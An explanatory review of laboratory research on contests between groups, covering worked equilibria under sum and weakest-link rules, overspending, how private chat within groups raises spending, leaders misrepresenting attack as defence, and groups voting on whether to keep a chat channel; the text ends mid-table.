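# Communication within and between competing groups, and its effect on contest spending

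## What is a contest between groups, and why is the spending in it wasteful?

A group contest is a competition in which groups spend money, time or effort to win a prize, and nobody gets back what they spent. Economists use the idea to study lobbying, election campaigns, patent races, lawsuits and war. In an example from *Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011), two towns want the same county road budget, and the county government picks the winner based on how strongly the residents lobby. Each evening a resident spends on the campaign improves that town's chances, but lobbying doesn't change the size of the budget.

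The waste comes from that fixed budget. If both towns double their lobbying, each has the same chance of winning as before, but the residents have lost twice as many evenings. In this literature, waste means spending that changes who wins but produces nothing of value. The sums can be large. *Let's (Not) Escalate This!* (Heine and Riedl, 2025) cites the $14.4 billion spent on the 2020 US federal elections and the more than €113 million a year that technology firms spend on lobbying in the European Union. These totals don't show how much of the money was wasted or how hard anyone tried. An outsider sees only how well a contestant did, which depends on ability and luck as well as effort. Most of the evidence therefore comes from laboratories, where people compete with tokens that the experimenter can count and later exchanges for cash.

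### The rules of the game

Every contest needs a rule that turns spending into a chance of winning. Most experiments use the lottery rule, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980: a group's chance of winning equals its share of all effective spending. It works like a raffle. A group with 300 tickets against a rival's 100 wins three times out of four, and the smaller spender still has a chance. (The main alternative gives the prize to the highest spender for certain, and in contests between individuals it draws out even more spending.)

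A group contest also needs a rule for combining the members' spending into the group's strength. Under the sum rule, strength is the total of the members' spending, as with the lobbying towns. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the lowest amount any member spends. Sheremeta's example is a team in which each person has a separate task and one failure loses the contest for everyone. If three members spend 50 tokens each and the fourth spends 10, the team's strength is 10, and the other three have each wasted 40 tokens.

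The two rules differ in how much they encourage free-riding, which means leaving others in one's group to do the spending for a win that all members share. Under the sum rule the temptation is strong, because a resident who stays home for an evening barely weakens the town's campaign and can still use the new road if the town wins. Under the weakest-link rule, a member who spends less than the others lowers the whole group's chance of winning. Sheremeta tested both rules with groups of three, where one member valued the prize at 60 and the other two at 30. Under the sum rule, if all players were purely self-interested, the first member would spend 15 and the other two nothing. In the experiment, all three spent significantly more than these amounts. Under the weakest-link rule there was almost no free-riding, and members spent similar amounts, in line with the 7.5 that each would spend in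 the group's best equilibrium.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Researchers compare nearly every result in this field with an equilibrium, so a full worked example is useful.

### A worked example

Heine and Riedl put two groups of four people against each other. In each round, every person receives 120 tokens, decides how many to spend on lottery tickets for the group at one token each, and keeps the rest. The sum rule and the lottery rule apply. Each member of the winning group receives 480 tokens (1,920 for the group), and the losers receive nothing. If nobody buys a ticket, a fair draw decides the winner.

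Call the first group's total spending X and the second group's Y. A member of the first group who spends v tokens can expect to earn

120 − v + 480 × X / (X + Y).

One more ticket costs that member one token and raises the expected prize by 480 × Y / (X + Y)². Buying another ticket is worthwhile as long as this gain is above one token, so the first group stops buying when 480Y = (X + Y)². By the same reasoning, the second group stops when 480X = (X + Y)². Both conditions can hold only if X and Y are equal, which gives 480X = 4X², so X = 120. Each group spends 120 tokens, a quarter of one member's prize.

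The equilibrium determines the group's total spending but not how members divide it. Four members may spend 30 tokens each, or one may spend all 120 while the other three free-ride, and in both cases no member can gain by changing only their own spending. With an equal split, each member expects to earn 120 − 30 + 240 = 330 tokens. If nobody in either group spent anything, each member would still have a one-half chance of winning and would expect to earn 120 + 240 = 360.

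| Each member spends | Each group spends | Chance of winning | Expected earnings per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 360 |
| 30 (equilibrium) | 120 | 1/2 | 330 |
| 90 | 360 | 1/2 | 270 |
| 120 (everything) | 480 | 1/2 | 240 |

So the eight people together spend 240 tokens, an eighth of the prize, and end up with the same odds they started with. Spending nothing would be best for the eight as a group, but it is not an equilibrium. If everyone else spends nothing, a single member who buys one ticket wins for certain and earns 119 + 480 = 599 tokens instead of 360.

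Members free-ride because each weighs the cost of a ticket against their own 480 tokens and ignores the 1,440 that the other three would win. A group that acted as one and counted all four prizes would spend far more. Free-riding looks like a failure to cooperate from inside the group, but it reduces waste across the two groups.

With the same numbers but the weakest-link rule, any level from 0 to 120 tokens per person is an equilibrium if everyone in both groups chooses it. Nobody gains by going above the others in their group, since the extra tokens don't count, and nobody gains by dropping below them. Members therefore have to guess which level the others have in mind, and a short conversation could settle that.

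### Talk, and who can hear it

Conversation in these experiments is nearly always cheap talk, meaning that messages are free and not binding. In theory, it should change little in the sum-rule contest. Suppose the two groups promise each other to spend nothing. Anyone who believes the promise could earn 599 tokens by breaking it, and anyone who sees this has no reason to believe the promise. Heine and Riedl accordingly predict the same 120 tokens per group when one member of each group, the leader, can chat with the rival leader for 45 seconds before each round. But they note that the same eight people meet for 15 rounds, and repeated play allows more equilibria than a single round does, so an understanding between rivals is harder to rule out than the one-round argument suggests.

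The experiments use four main communication arrangements. With no talk, each person decides alone, knowing at most what others did in earlier rounds. A within-group channel carries messages that only members of one group can see. A between-group channel carries messages from one rival group to the other, and the members of a group may have no way to confer among themselves. The leaders' chat is a narrow case of this. Under open communication, all members of both groups can talk, within and across groups. In weakest-link contest experiments, which Heine and Riedl take as a precedent for their own, talk within groups raised spending and talk between groups lowered it.

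### What people spend when nobody can talk

Even without communicating, people spend much more than the equilibrium. Researchers first saw this in contests between individuals. Millner and Pratt ran the earliest laboratory test in 1989, with pairs of people competing for $8. In equilibrium each would spend $2, but on average participants spent significantly more. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, collected 30 such experiments and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess was 72%, and the significant excesses ranged from 10% to 256%. In some studies the average participant lost money by taking part.

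Groups overspend even more. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reviews experiments with two groups of four under the sum rule, in which spending was up to five times the equilibrium and there was very little free-riding. In Heine and Riedl's sessions, average spending across all versions was almost three times the 120 tokens. That is close to the third row of the table, where each member gives up about 90 tokens of expected earnings for an even chance of winning.

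*Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared groups with individuals. In theory the size of a party should not affect what it spends, since each member considers only their own prize. In the laboratory both individuals and groups spent more than the equilibrium amount, and groups spent substantially more than individuals. Abbink and colleagues then let members of a group punish one another. In theory this should not have changed spending either, but it raised it further, to as much as nine times the equilibrium according to Sheremeta's review of group contests. Punishment discourages free-riding, which had been holding spending down. The same review cites a later experiment in which groups with the power to punish outperformed groups without it, so a single group may want that power even though all groups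 end up poorer when everyone has it.

### Why people overspend

Expecting rivals to spend heavily does not explain why people spend so much. Under the lottery rule, a self-interested player who expects heavy spending from the other side should cut back. In the worked example, if members of one group expected the other to spend 360 tokens, their own best total would be about 56. Their best total is never more than 120, whatever the other group spends. Sheremeta makes the same point about individuals, and adds that people still overspend when they can see the opponent's choice before making their own.

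Mistakes explain part of the excess. A participant who understood nothing and picked a number at random would spend half their allowance on average. In the worked example, that is 60 tokens a person and 240 a group, twice the equilibrium. Sheremeta tested this with four-person contests that had an equilibrium of 22.5. People with an allowance of 60 spent 29.3 on average, and people with an allowance of 40 spent 21.0, much as random error would suggest. However, a larger allowance also makes people richer, so they may spend more freely. Of the 30 studies, the two that found no significant excess both set low limits on spending. Errors near the equilibrium also cost little. A member who doubles their spending from 30 to 60 tokens while everyone else spends the same loses about 3 tokens of expected earnings, which is less than one cent at Heine and Riedl's exchange rate. Still, random guessing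 would raise a group's average spending only to 240 tokens, and Heine and Riedl's groups spent well above that.

Some people like winning for its own sake. After participants had competed for a prize of 120 over 30 rounds, Sheremeta asked them to bid once more for a prize of zero, and told them that they would pay for their bids and receive nothing. More than 40% bid a positive amount, and they tended to have spent more in the earlier rounds as well. Some of them may have bid because the experimenter had asked for a bid, or because they were confused, so the 40% is best read as an upper estimate of the share who bid for the joy of winning. That joy also cannot easily explain all of the extra spending. In the worked example, a group's equilibrium spending would triple only if each member valued winning itself at 960 tokens, twice the money at stake.

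A related motive is the wish to come out ahead of others. A ticket is worth more to someone who cares about relative payoff, because it raises their own side's expected prize and lowers the other side's by the same amount. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, 67% of participants behaved as though they sought this kind of status. Overconfidence may also contribute. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2025) shows mathematically that players who overrate the effect of their own effort spend more if their overconfidence is modest relative to the number of players, and less if it is high.

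All of these motives apply to a person competing alone, so none of them explains why groups spend more than individuals. The leading explanation is loyalty to the group. In many experiments, people contribute more to a common pot than self-interest would justify, even without a rival, and a contest gives them a cause to contribute to. Psychologists add that people with a strong sense of membership distinguish less between their own welfare and the group's. A harsher version of this explanation is that people are both generous towards their own side and hostile towards the other. Sheremeta's review finds good evidence for the generosity and much less for the hostility. If that is right, much of the excess spending in group contests comes from generosity towards teammates. How much each motive contributes is unsettled, and the motives may well reinforce one another.

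### What the word "waste" assumes

The spending in Heine and Riedl's contest is wasteful by design. A ticket affects only the chance of winning, so the eight players together lose every token they spend and would do best to spend nothing. Lobbying for a fixed road budget is close to this. A patent race may be different, because the losers' research can still be useful to others, and a firm that sets its sales teams against each other keeps the extra sales. When effort produces something besides the win, reducing it may be a loss. The players' own incentives are the same, so the equilibrium does not change, but zero spending is no longer the ideal.

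## Why does talk inside a group raise its spending?

In Heine and Riedl's contest, four self-interested people spend only 120 tokens in total, because each ignores what a win would bring the other three. If they can talk first, they can agree on how much each should spend, taking into account all four members' prizes instead of just their own. Economists say that such a group acts as one, meaning that its members choose the spending that maximizes their total payoff.

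Under the weakest-link rule, there is little free-riding for talk to reduce. Talk still raises spending, because it removes members' uncertainty about what the others will do.

### Acting as one under the sum rule

Treat the four members as a single player who owns all 480 tokens and would win 1,920. If this group spends X and the rival spends Y, the members' combined expected earnings are

480 − X + 1,920 × X / (X + Y).

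One more ticket raises the group's expected prize by 1,920 × Y / (X + Y)², so the group keeps buying until 1,920Y = (X + Y)². If the rival group also acts as a single player, then 1,920X = (X + Y)² as well. X and Y are therefore equal, which gives 1,920X = 4X² and X = 480. Both groups spend their whole endowment, and each member expects 120 − 120 + 240 = 240 tokens, compared with 330 in the equilibrium where members free-ride.

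Neither group gains by cutting its spending alone. A group that dropped to 360 tokens while its rival stayed at 480 would win only 43% of the time, and its members would expect 236 tokens each. The damage also grows with group size. Self-interested members spend a quarter of one person's prize in total, whatever the group's size, whereas a group acting as one spends a quarter of all its members' prizes combined. Acting as one therefore raises spending fourfold in a group of four, and would raise it tenfold in a group of ten if the members had enough tokens.

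An agreement to spend everything is fragile, though, because a member who promises 120 tokens but keeps them while the other three spend theirs expects 326 tokens, instead of the 240 from keeping the promise. A purely self-interested member would therefore agree in the chat and then spend nothing. If talk does overcome free-riding, it must work through something other than self-interest.

*Do Intergroup Conflicts Necessarily Result from Outgroup Hate?* (Mäs and Dijkstra, 2014) reports a conflict game between two groups of three, in which each person starts a round with 10 points. A member who gives a point to the group loses that point, but each of the three members, including the giver, receives two thirds of a point, and each of the three rivals loses half a point. A self-interested person keeps all 10 points, but a group maximizing its total earnings gives all 30, because each point given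 returns two to the group. If both groups give everything, each person ends the round with 5 points instead of the 10 they would have if nobody gave. Members who could send one another short messages gave 89% of their points, 31% more than members who could not.

Mäs and Dijkstra examined why the messages worked. Their results didn't support the view of some economists that people keep their word to avoid the guilt of letting down someone who relied on it. Messages of encouragement and thanks did seem to matter. They are free to send, and the receiver may value them a good deal. That part of the analysis was exploratory, so the result is tentative.

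### Acting as one under the weakest-link rule

Now take two groups of three with a prize of 60 francs for each member of the winning group, where the lowest spender sets the group's strength. If everyone in one group spends x and the rival's lowest spender spends y, each member of the first group expects to gain

60 × x / (x + y) − x.

As before, spending more than one's teammates is pointless. Spending one franc less lowers the expected prize by roughly 60 × y / (x + y)², so nobody wants to cut back as long as that loss is at least one franc, or 60y ≥ (x + y)². When both groups spend the same amount x, the condition becomes 60x ≥ 4x², or x ≤ 15. Everyone in both groups spending the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 15 francs, is therefore an equilibrium.

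Teammates have no conflict of interest here because they all pay the same and win the same. The best spending level for one is the best for all three, and the only difficulty is reaching it together. Suppose both groups have settled at 8 francs, which gives each person an expected gain of 22. If one group alone moved up to 14, its members would expect 24. But a member who tries 14 alone wastes six francs, so without talk the group may well stay at 8. A minute of conversation can let its members agree to move together.

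The rival's best reply to 14 is about 15, and the best reply to 15 is 15. Two groups that each act as one therefore end up at the top of the range, where everyone expects to gain 15 francs instead of 22. Unlike a promise under the sum rule, an agreement on 15 is self-enforcing. A member who drops to 10 while the others stay at 15 expects to gain 14 francs instead of 15.

### What happened when weakest-link groups could talk

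Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang ran this contest in the laboratory, with and without talk, for *Communication and efficiency in competitive coordination games* (2012). They analysed both versions again, alongside new ones, in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games* (2015). Each version had 48 students in eight pairs of groups. A group faced the same rival for all 30 periods, and everyone received 60 francs, worth $2, at the start of each period. In the version with talk, members had 60 seconds to chat privately within their group, and then chose their spending separately. After each period, both groups learned the lowest effort on each side.

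| Average per person, in francs | No talk | Talk within both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effort | 0 to 15 | 15 |
| Actual effort | 11.18 | 20.13 |
| Lowest effort in the group | 8.29 | 18.86 |
| Effort above the group's lowest | 2.89 | 1.27 |
| Expected payoff, beyond the 60 francs | 18.82 | 9.87 |

Talk helped members match one another's effort. The francs wasted because a teammate had spent less fell by more than half. But the lowest effort in a group more than doubled, and that cost far more than the better matching saved. The payoff row follows from the effort row because one of the two groups always wins, so the average person receives 30 francs in prize money and loses whatever they spent. Total spending by the six people in a contest rose from 37% of the prize to 67%. The differences between the two columns are statistically significant, although each is based on only eight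 pairs of groups.

The loss comes from the contest, not from coordination. Talk helps people coordinate on better outcomes in many games without a rival. Cason and colleagues also cite a team tournament by Sutter and Strassmair in which teams put in more effort after talking, and this raised payoffs.

### Spending beyond the prediction

Groups that could talk spent about a third more than the 15 francs predicted for a group that acts as a single player. Part of the explanation may be that such a group also overspends like a single player. The groups' excess was about half the 72% median that Sheremeta found among individuals.

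A group also loses little by spending too much. Suppose the rival's lowest spender puts in 18.86 francs, the average with talk. The best reply is just under 15 francs, but a group that matches the 18.86 loses less than half a franc per member, or about one and a half cents. A group would hardly notice that from one period to the next. This explains why groups fail to correct the overspending, but not why they start to overspend.

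The chats suggest that some members valued winning itself. One wrote, "we might earn 10 francs less, but we can increase chances of winning". If each member valued a win at about 20 francs on top of the 60-franc prize, a group acting as one would spend 20 francs per member, close to what these groups spent. Members who wanted to come out ahead of the rival group, and would give up about a third of a franc to cut a rival's earnings by one franc, should also spend about 20. The amounts spent therefore can't show which motive was at work, or whether both were.

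Cason and colleagues add that talk may strengthen members' sense of belonging, so that each cares more about the group's success. Messages such as "our group rocks" fit that idea. This loyalty should matter less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because teammates under the weakest-link rule already want the same level of effort. It raises spending above 15 only if members come to care about winning for its own sake or about beating the other group.

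### What members say to each other

Cason and colleagues also had two people, who weren't told what the study was meant to test, sort the contents of every chat into 16 categories. The researchers kept only the categories on which the two readers agreed well. Between 76% and 92% of chats ended in agreement, depending on the version of the experiment. In some versions only one group could talk, and in others groups voted on whether to have a channel. Members decided to stick with what they had been doing in 30% to 40% of chats. They called for raising effort and winning in 17% to 38%, and for holding back in 13% to 23%.

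Effort varied with what members urged each other to do, but not with reaching agreement in itself. Where both groups could talk, effort per person was 5.66 francs higher in periods with a call to compete and 10.53 francs lower in periods with a call to hold back, controlling for what both groups had spent in the previous period. Verbal bullying occurred in only 1% to 3% of chats but was associated with much higher effort. It may play the same role as punishment in Abbink and colleagues' contests.

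Cason and colleagues suggest that talk of winning helps explain why communication makes groups more aggressive, but their data only partly support this. When both groups had been given a channel, calls to compete came up in 33% of chats and calls to hold back in 23%. Multiplying each share by its association with effort gives a rise of about 1.9 francs for calls to compete and a fall of about 2.4 for calls to hold back, so the two roughly cancel out. Among groups that had voted for their channel, calls to compete outweighed calls to hold back by about 2 francs. In both cases, the net effect is small compared with the 9-franc gap between groups that could talk and groups that could not. The chats also don't show that the messages caused the spending, since a group that has already decided to spend more will probably say so.

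More of the rise probably comes from the agreements themselves. Without talk, members' spending stays near that of the most cautious member, but members who talk can raise their spending together and keep it there. In groups that talked, the group's effort in one period strongly predicted each member's effort in the next.

### Unequal groups

Talk makes groups of the same size equally strong and equally wasteful. Zhang (2016), in *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods*, set groups of three against groups of five. Each person had one token and could keep it or give it to the group. The group that collected more tokens always won a prize of 18 tokens, which its members shared equally. If the groups tied, they split the prize. Six pairs of groups played 20 periods without talk, and another six played with 90 seconds of private group chat before each decision.

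Four tokens guarantee the large group a win, because the small group has only three. A fifth would be wasted, so one member should keep theirs, and everyone would like to be that member. Without talk, the large groups often failed to settle who would keep their token. They gave four or more tokens in 74% of periods with talk and 24% without, and won 88.3% of contests with talk and 56.7% without.

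In the first period, all six large groups proposed a rota under which members took turns keeping their token. Small groups almost never discussed one. More of their messages were about guessing what the other side would do and being unpredictable themselves, and they gave nothing in 59% of periods, up from 7.5% without talk.

| Average per period, in tokens | No talk | Talk within both groups |
|---|---|---|
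| Given by the group of three | 1.92 | 1.07 |
| Given by the group of five | 2.78 | 3.70 |
| Given by both | 4.70 | 4.77 |
| Earned by the group of three | 6.56 | 3.36 |
| Earned by the group of five | 14.75 | 17.88 |

With talk, the small group spent less and the large group spent more, leaving total spending almost unchanged. Earnings also shifted from the small group to the large one. A small group that gave nothing and always lost would have earned 3 tokens a period, so with talk its members did only slightly better than if they had stayed out of the contest. Under the lottery rule they would have had more reason to keep spending, since even a weak group sometimes wins. Zhang notes that talk has raised spending in a sum-rule lottery contest, though between groups of equal size.

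Zhang also tested whether groups that talk act as one. In one control version, the members of each group had to agree unanimously on a single contribution and shared its cost equally, so no one could free-ride. In another, two individuals competed, one with three tokens and the other with five. The larger side won 89.3% of contests in the unanimous version and 85.9% in the version with individuals, against 88.3% for large groups that merely talked. Average contributions were also close, and the differences were not statistically significant. With six or seven pairs of groups in a version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but these figures are the most direct evidence that talk makes a group act somewhat like a single player.

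According to Sheremeta's review, larger groups were more likely to win in every experiment that compared group sizes, even where theory predicted the opposite. In Zhang's contests, too, large groups won far more often than they lost even without talk, and talk let them use much more of their size advantage.

### Hostile, or only organised?

Another possible explanation for these results is that private conversation turns people against the other group. One student in the weakest-link experiment, for example, wrote "wow group b is stupid". Spending totals can't show whether people spend to help their own group or to hurt the other, because in an ordinary contest every token does both.

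Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation*, designed a game that separates the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm a rival group. Each member of two groups receives some money and can keep it or put it into either of two pools. One pool benefits the member's own group. The other also benefits that group, but takes money from the rival group. People who only want to help their teammates have no reason to use the harmful pool. Nearly all contributions went to the harmless pool. When members could talk among themselves beforehand, they gave more to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one.

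Mäs and Dijkstra see a weakness in that design. Choosing the harmful pool when a harmless one is available is openly spiteful, and even people who dislike the other group may not want to look spiteful. They therefore compared two games in which contributing always helped one's own group. Contributions also hurt the rival group in the Conflict game and helped it by the same amount in the Harmony game. People who wanted to harm the other group should have given more in Conflict, but participants gave 5.53 of their 10 points there and 0.78 more in Harmony. Their contributions closely followed what they expected from their teammates and showed no clear link to what they expected from the rivals. Participants were, if anything, a little reluctant to do harm, yet group messages in the second experiment still raised contributions in the harmful game to 89%.

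So hostility isn't needed. Organised goodwill among teammates is enough to produce the damage when the contest offers no harmless way to help them.

The groups in these experiments had no history, though, because group B was made up of anonymous strangers whom the experimenter had assigned a few minutes earlier. In *Steeling Ourselves*, Greijdanus, Postmes and colleagues (2015) studied a real but mild conflict between students in the Dutch city of Groningen and other residents, who see students as noisy and untidy. The researchers asked 134 students to form an impression of the situation, either alone on paper or in a five-minute discussion with other students. They told some of the students that they would then meet residents face to face.

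Among discussion groups that expected a meeting, 83% told stories of hostile encounters with residents, compared with 30% of the other discussion groups. Students also rated how students in general felt about the residents, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.00 among those who had talked and expected a meeting, and between 0.14 and 0.62 in the other three conditions. Students who had talked before an expected meeting also identified more strongly with other students and thought better of the traits that residents hold against them. Neither talking nor expecting a meeting had these effects on attitudes towards residents or loyalty to students on its own.

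This is evidence that talk can harden people against a rival under some conditions. The two sides were already quarrelling, and the talk took place with a confrontation looming. Competing firms or political parties may be closer to that case than strangers in a laboratory. But Greijdanus and colleagues measured attitudes, not spending, and the hostile stories did not statistically account for the harsher view of the residents. How much more such groups would spend in a contest is unknown.

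### When a leader misleads the group

In the experiments so far, teammates had the same information and much the same interests. But a leader may know more than the followers and stand to gain from a fight that the followers pay for. *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* (Snijder, Gross and De Dreu, 2025) examined how leaders use that position.

Snijder and colleagues began with declarations of war from 1508 to 1941. Of the 237 they could classify, 120 came from attackers and 117 from defenders. Self-defence was a stated reason in 81% of the defenders' declarations and 64% of the attackers'. They counted whichever side used force first as the attacker, which is consistent but crude, since some attacking leaders may sincerely have felt threatened.

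A laboratory contest removed that doubt. Groups had one leader and two followers, and in each round one group attacked and the other defended. The followers each had 20 points and decided how much to spend on the fight. If the attacking followers spent more than the defending ones, they took whatever the defenders had left. Otherwise, everyone kept their remaining points. The leaders spent nothing, but the winning leader took the losing leader's points. Only the leaders knew which role their group had, and they reported a role to their followers before the spending began. In one version they had to tell the truth, and in the other they could lie.

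When leaders of attacking groups could lie, they claimed to be defending in 39% of rounds and expected this to make their followers spend more. Their followers spent about 3.6 points more, and their group won more often. Over time, spending fell in the honest version and rose in the version that allowed lies. The attacking leaders earned more when they could lie, but everyone else earned less, and overall welfare was about 11% lower. When followers could donate points to their leaders at the end, they gave dishonest leaders as much as honest ones.

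The lie raises spending by changing what followers believe is at stake. They spend more to protect what their side already has, so loyalty to the group again raises spending without any hatred of the rival. The lie probably works best when followers can't check it, as here, and an independent source of information could weaken its effect.

People are also poor at telling from a speech whether the speaker is attacking or defending. Snijder and colleagues showed 252 British participants short extracts from real war speeches, with names and places removed, and paid them for correctly identifying the speaker's side. Half of the extracts came from attackers, but participants attributed 62% of all the extracts to defenders. They recognised 69% of the defenders and only 46% of the attackers. They also gave more support to leaders they took for defenders, whether or not they were right.

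Two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, did the same task. GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the human readers and classified 62% of the extracts as defensive. The newer GPT-4 classified 83% as defensive. It correctly identified 89% of the defenders' speeches but only 22% of the attackers', so most of its success with defenders came from labelling most extracts as defensive. Both models also gave higher trust ratings to the leaders they had classified as defenders. Much stronger models have since replaced these two, and the task involved reading speeches, not spending in a contest.

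## Would groups give up their private channel?

When both weakest-link groups could talk, their members earned about half as much as when neither could, so both groups would gain if both gave up the chat. Whether either would do so depends partly on how a group without a chat fares against a rival that has one. Cason and colleagues investigated this by running two more versions of their experiment with the same contest. In one, only one of the two groups could talk. In the other, each group voted on whether to have a chat.

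### When only one group can talk

The one-sided version had 48 students in eight pairs of groups. In each pair, one group could chat privately for 60 seconds before every decision and the other could not.

| Average per person, in francs | Group with a chat | Rival without a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 13.99 | 11.30 |
| Lowest effort in the group | 13.56 | 8.85 |
| Effort above the group's lowest | 0.43 | 2.45 |
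| Expected payoff, beyond the 60 francs | 22.71 | 12.01 |

The groups with a chat spent more than their rivals without one and wasted almost nothing on mismatched effort. Both differences are statistically significant. Judging by the payoffs, the groups with a chat had about a 61% chance of winning. One student wrote, "i bet we'd be dumb like them if we couldn't talk". The groups without a chat spent almost exactly what people spent when neither group could talk (11.18 francs), so facing a rival that could talk didn't change their spending much.

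When only one group could talk, chat mostly shifted earnings from the silent group to the talking one. Total spending was 42% of the prize, compared with 37% when neither group could talk and 67% when both could. Relative to contests where neither could talk, earnings averaged over all six people fell by only about 1.5 francs, but the silent group's members earned almost 7 francs less.

The talking groups were also restrained. A group that cared only about money and faced a rival spending 8.85 francs would spend about 14 per member, and these groups spent very close to that. If their members had valued winning at an extra 20 francs, which would explain the overspending when both groups talked, they should have spent about 18. So either the wish to win is weaker against a silent opponent, or something about two organised groups competing causes the overspending. Calls to compete came up in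 only 17% of these chats, half as often as when both groups talked. A group that is already ahead may see no reason to spend more. One student told teammates, "still do 5 cuz they're not changing".

### How groups voted

The voting version had 72 students in 12 pairs of groups. Nobody could talk in the first ten periods. Before period 11, each group voted on whether to open its own chat for the next ten periods, and before period 21 it voted again. A chat opened only if all three members voted for it. The researchers required unanimity because they expected most people to want a chat and hoped some groups would end up without one. The two groups in a pair could not consult each other before voting, and afterwards each learned whether its rival had opened a chat.

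In the first vote, 65 of the 72 students voted yes. The seven who voted no were in seven different groups, so 17 of the 24 groups opened a chat. Under majority rule, all 24 would have opened one. In the second vote, 68 students voted yes and 20 groups opened a chat.

| Pairs of groups | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups have a chat | 6 | 8 |
| Only one group has a chat | 5 | 4 |
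| Neither group has a chat | 1 | 0 |

Cason and colleagues found no significant differences in effort or payoffs between groups that had voted for a chat and groups that had simply received one. Each comparison had between seven and twelve pairs on each side, so it could have missed a modest difference.

By the second vote, most groups had played ten periods with a chat, and only one of these 17 groups then gave it up. That group had raised its effort from about 9 francs to 27.8, more than its rival's 22.3, but had won only 40% of the time. In period 20 one member broke the group's plan to spend 34 each and spent nothing, and another member then voted against the chat. Their opponents noticed, and one of them wrote, "they lose the advantage". Four other groups opened a chat for the first time, and all four had earned less than their rivals over the previous ten periods.

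### The argument that channels are a dilemma

Cason and colleagues compare the choice to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. Their argument assumes that a group with a chat acts as a single player and that a group without a chat behaves as before.

In the earlier example, two groups without a chat settle at 8 francs, and each member expects to gain 22. If one group opens a chat, it can move to 14 francs and its members expect to gain 24, while members of the other group, still at 8, expect only about 14. If the second group also opens a chat, both groups move to 15 francs and every member expects to gain 15. Opening a chat therefore raises each member's expected gain by about 2 francs if the other group has no chat and about 1 franc if it has one, but when both groups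 open a chat, every member expects 7 francs less than when neither had one.

The second step holds whatever the silent group spends at first. If its members each spend x francs and the talking rival gives its best reply, they expect to gain √(60x) − x, which is at most 15 francs and reaches 15 only when x is 15. Opening a chat is therefore a weakly dominant choice, meaning that it is never worse than staying silent and is sometimes better. By this argument, no group would give up its chat unilaterally.

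### What the chat was worth in practice

The measured payoffs support only half of the argument. The table compares them with the worked example. The fourth column comes from the versions where the researchers decided who could talk, and the last column comes from the version with votes.

| Own group | Rival group | Worked example | Chat assigned | Chat chosen by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | No chat | 22 | 18.82 | 16.40 |
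| Chat | No chat | 24 | 22.71 | 17.99 |
| No chat | Chat | 14 | 12.01 | 11.66 |
| Chat | Chat | 15 | 9.87 | 8.87 |

When the researchers assigned the channels, groups with a chat earned 3.89 francs more per member than groups without one if their rival had no chat, but 2.14 francs less if it did. The last column shows the same pattern, although this evidence is weaker because those groups chose their own situation and the 16.40 comes mostly from the first ten periods, when everyone was still learning.

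If these averages are right, the game is closer to chicken than to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants to keep going if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will keep going. Similarly, a group would want a chat only if it expected its rival not to have one. At the payoffs in the fourth column, opening a chat raises a group's expected earnings only if the chance that its rival has one is below about 65%. In the second vote, 83% of groups opened a chat, so a typical group would have earned about a franc more per period by not opening one.

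But neither the gain of 3.89 francs nor the loss of 2.14 is statistically significant. With eight pairs of groups in each version, the experiment can't show whether the choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game of chicken, or a case where a group's own chat makes little difference to its earnings. The harm to the other side is much clearer. When a rival could talk, members of a silent group earned 6.81 francs less and members of a talking group earned 12.84 less, and both differences are significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that groups would earn more if they gave up their chats together, but weak evidence that any one group has a financial reason to keep its own.

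The argument fails when two talking groups compete. In theory they stop at 15 francs each, but in the laboratory they spent 20. Had they stopped at 15, they would have earned 15 francs, more than the 12.01 that silent groups earned against a talking rival, and the dilemma would have held. Opening a chat also seems to make a rival that can already talk spend more. The lowest effort in a talking group averaged 13.56 francs against a silent rival and 18.86 against a talking one, while the worked example predicts a rise of only one franc.

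### Why groups voted for a chat anyway

Even if chatting raised earnings slightly, money alone would probably not explain nearly unanimous votes. Cason and colleagues note that people often fail to choose weakly dominant options in other experiments, such as sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. They suggest several other motives.

People may simply like to talk, especially when they face a conflict. In most periods all three members joined in, and each sent two or three lines. Going without a chat saved no time, because groups without one had to wait the same 60 seconds before they could decide. Some yes votes may have come from people who preferred chatting to waiting in silence.

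Others may have wanted to win, or to earn more than the other group. Against a talking rival, a chat raises a group's chance of winning from about 39% to 50%, which would be worth 2.14 francs to a member who valued a win at about 19 francs beyond the prize. A chat also closes a gap of 10.70 francs between the two groups' earnings. Someone willing to give up one franc to gain five relative to the other group would therefore want a chat whatever the rival did, and a group of such people would face a Prisoner's Dilemma after all. Talking groups held back against silent rivals, which is evidence against a strong desire to win, but fairly mild preferences would be enough to make a group want a chat.

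The last suggestion is that members wanted to strengthen their sense of being a group. One wrote, "it was good working with you guys".

In a different experiment, most groups chose to act together even when it cost them money. Kölle (2022), in *Governance and competition*, had 354 students compete in groups of three under the sum rule, without chat. In the first part, some groups let each member decide their own spending, some voted and everyone had to spend the middle of the three proposals, and some had one member decide for all three. Groups spent 94.4 points in total when members decided individually and 146.7 when they voted. Then new groups formed and chose their own method. Of the 118 groups, 58 chose voting, 24 put one member in charge and 36 kept decisions individual.

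| Average earnings per person, in points | Rival decides individually | Rival votes |
|---|---|---|
| Own group decides individually | 133.8 | 117.1 |
| Own group votes | 121.3 | 99.4 |

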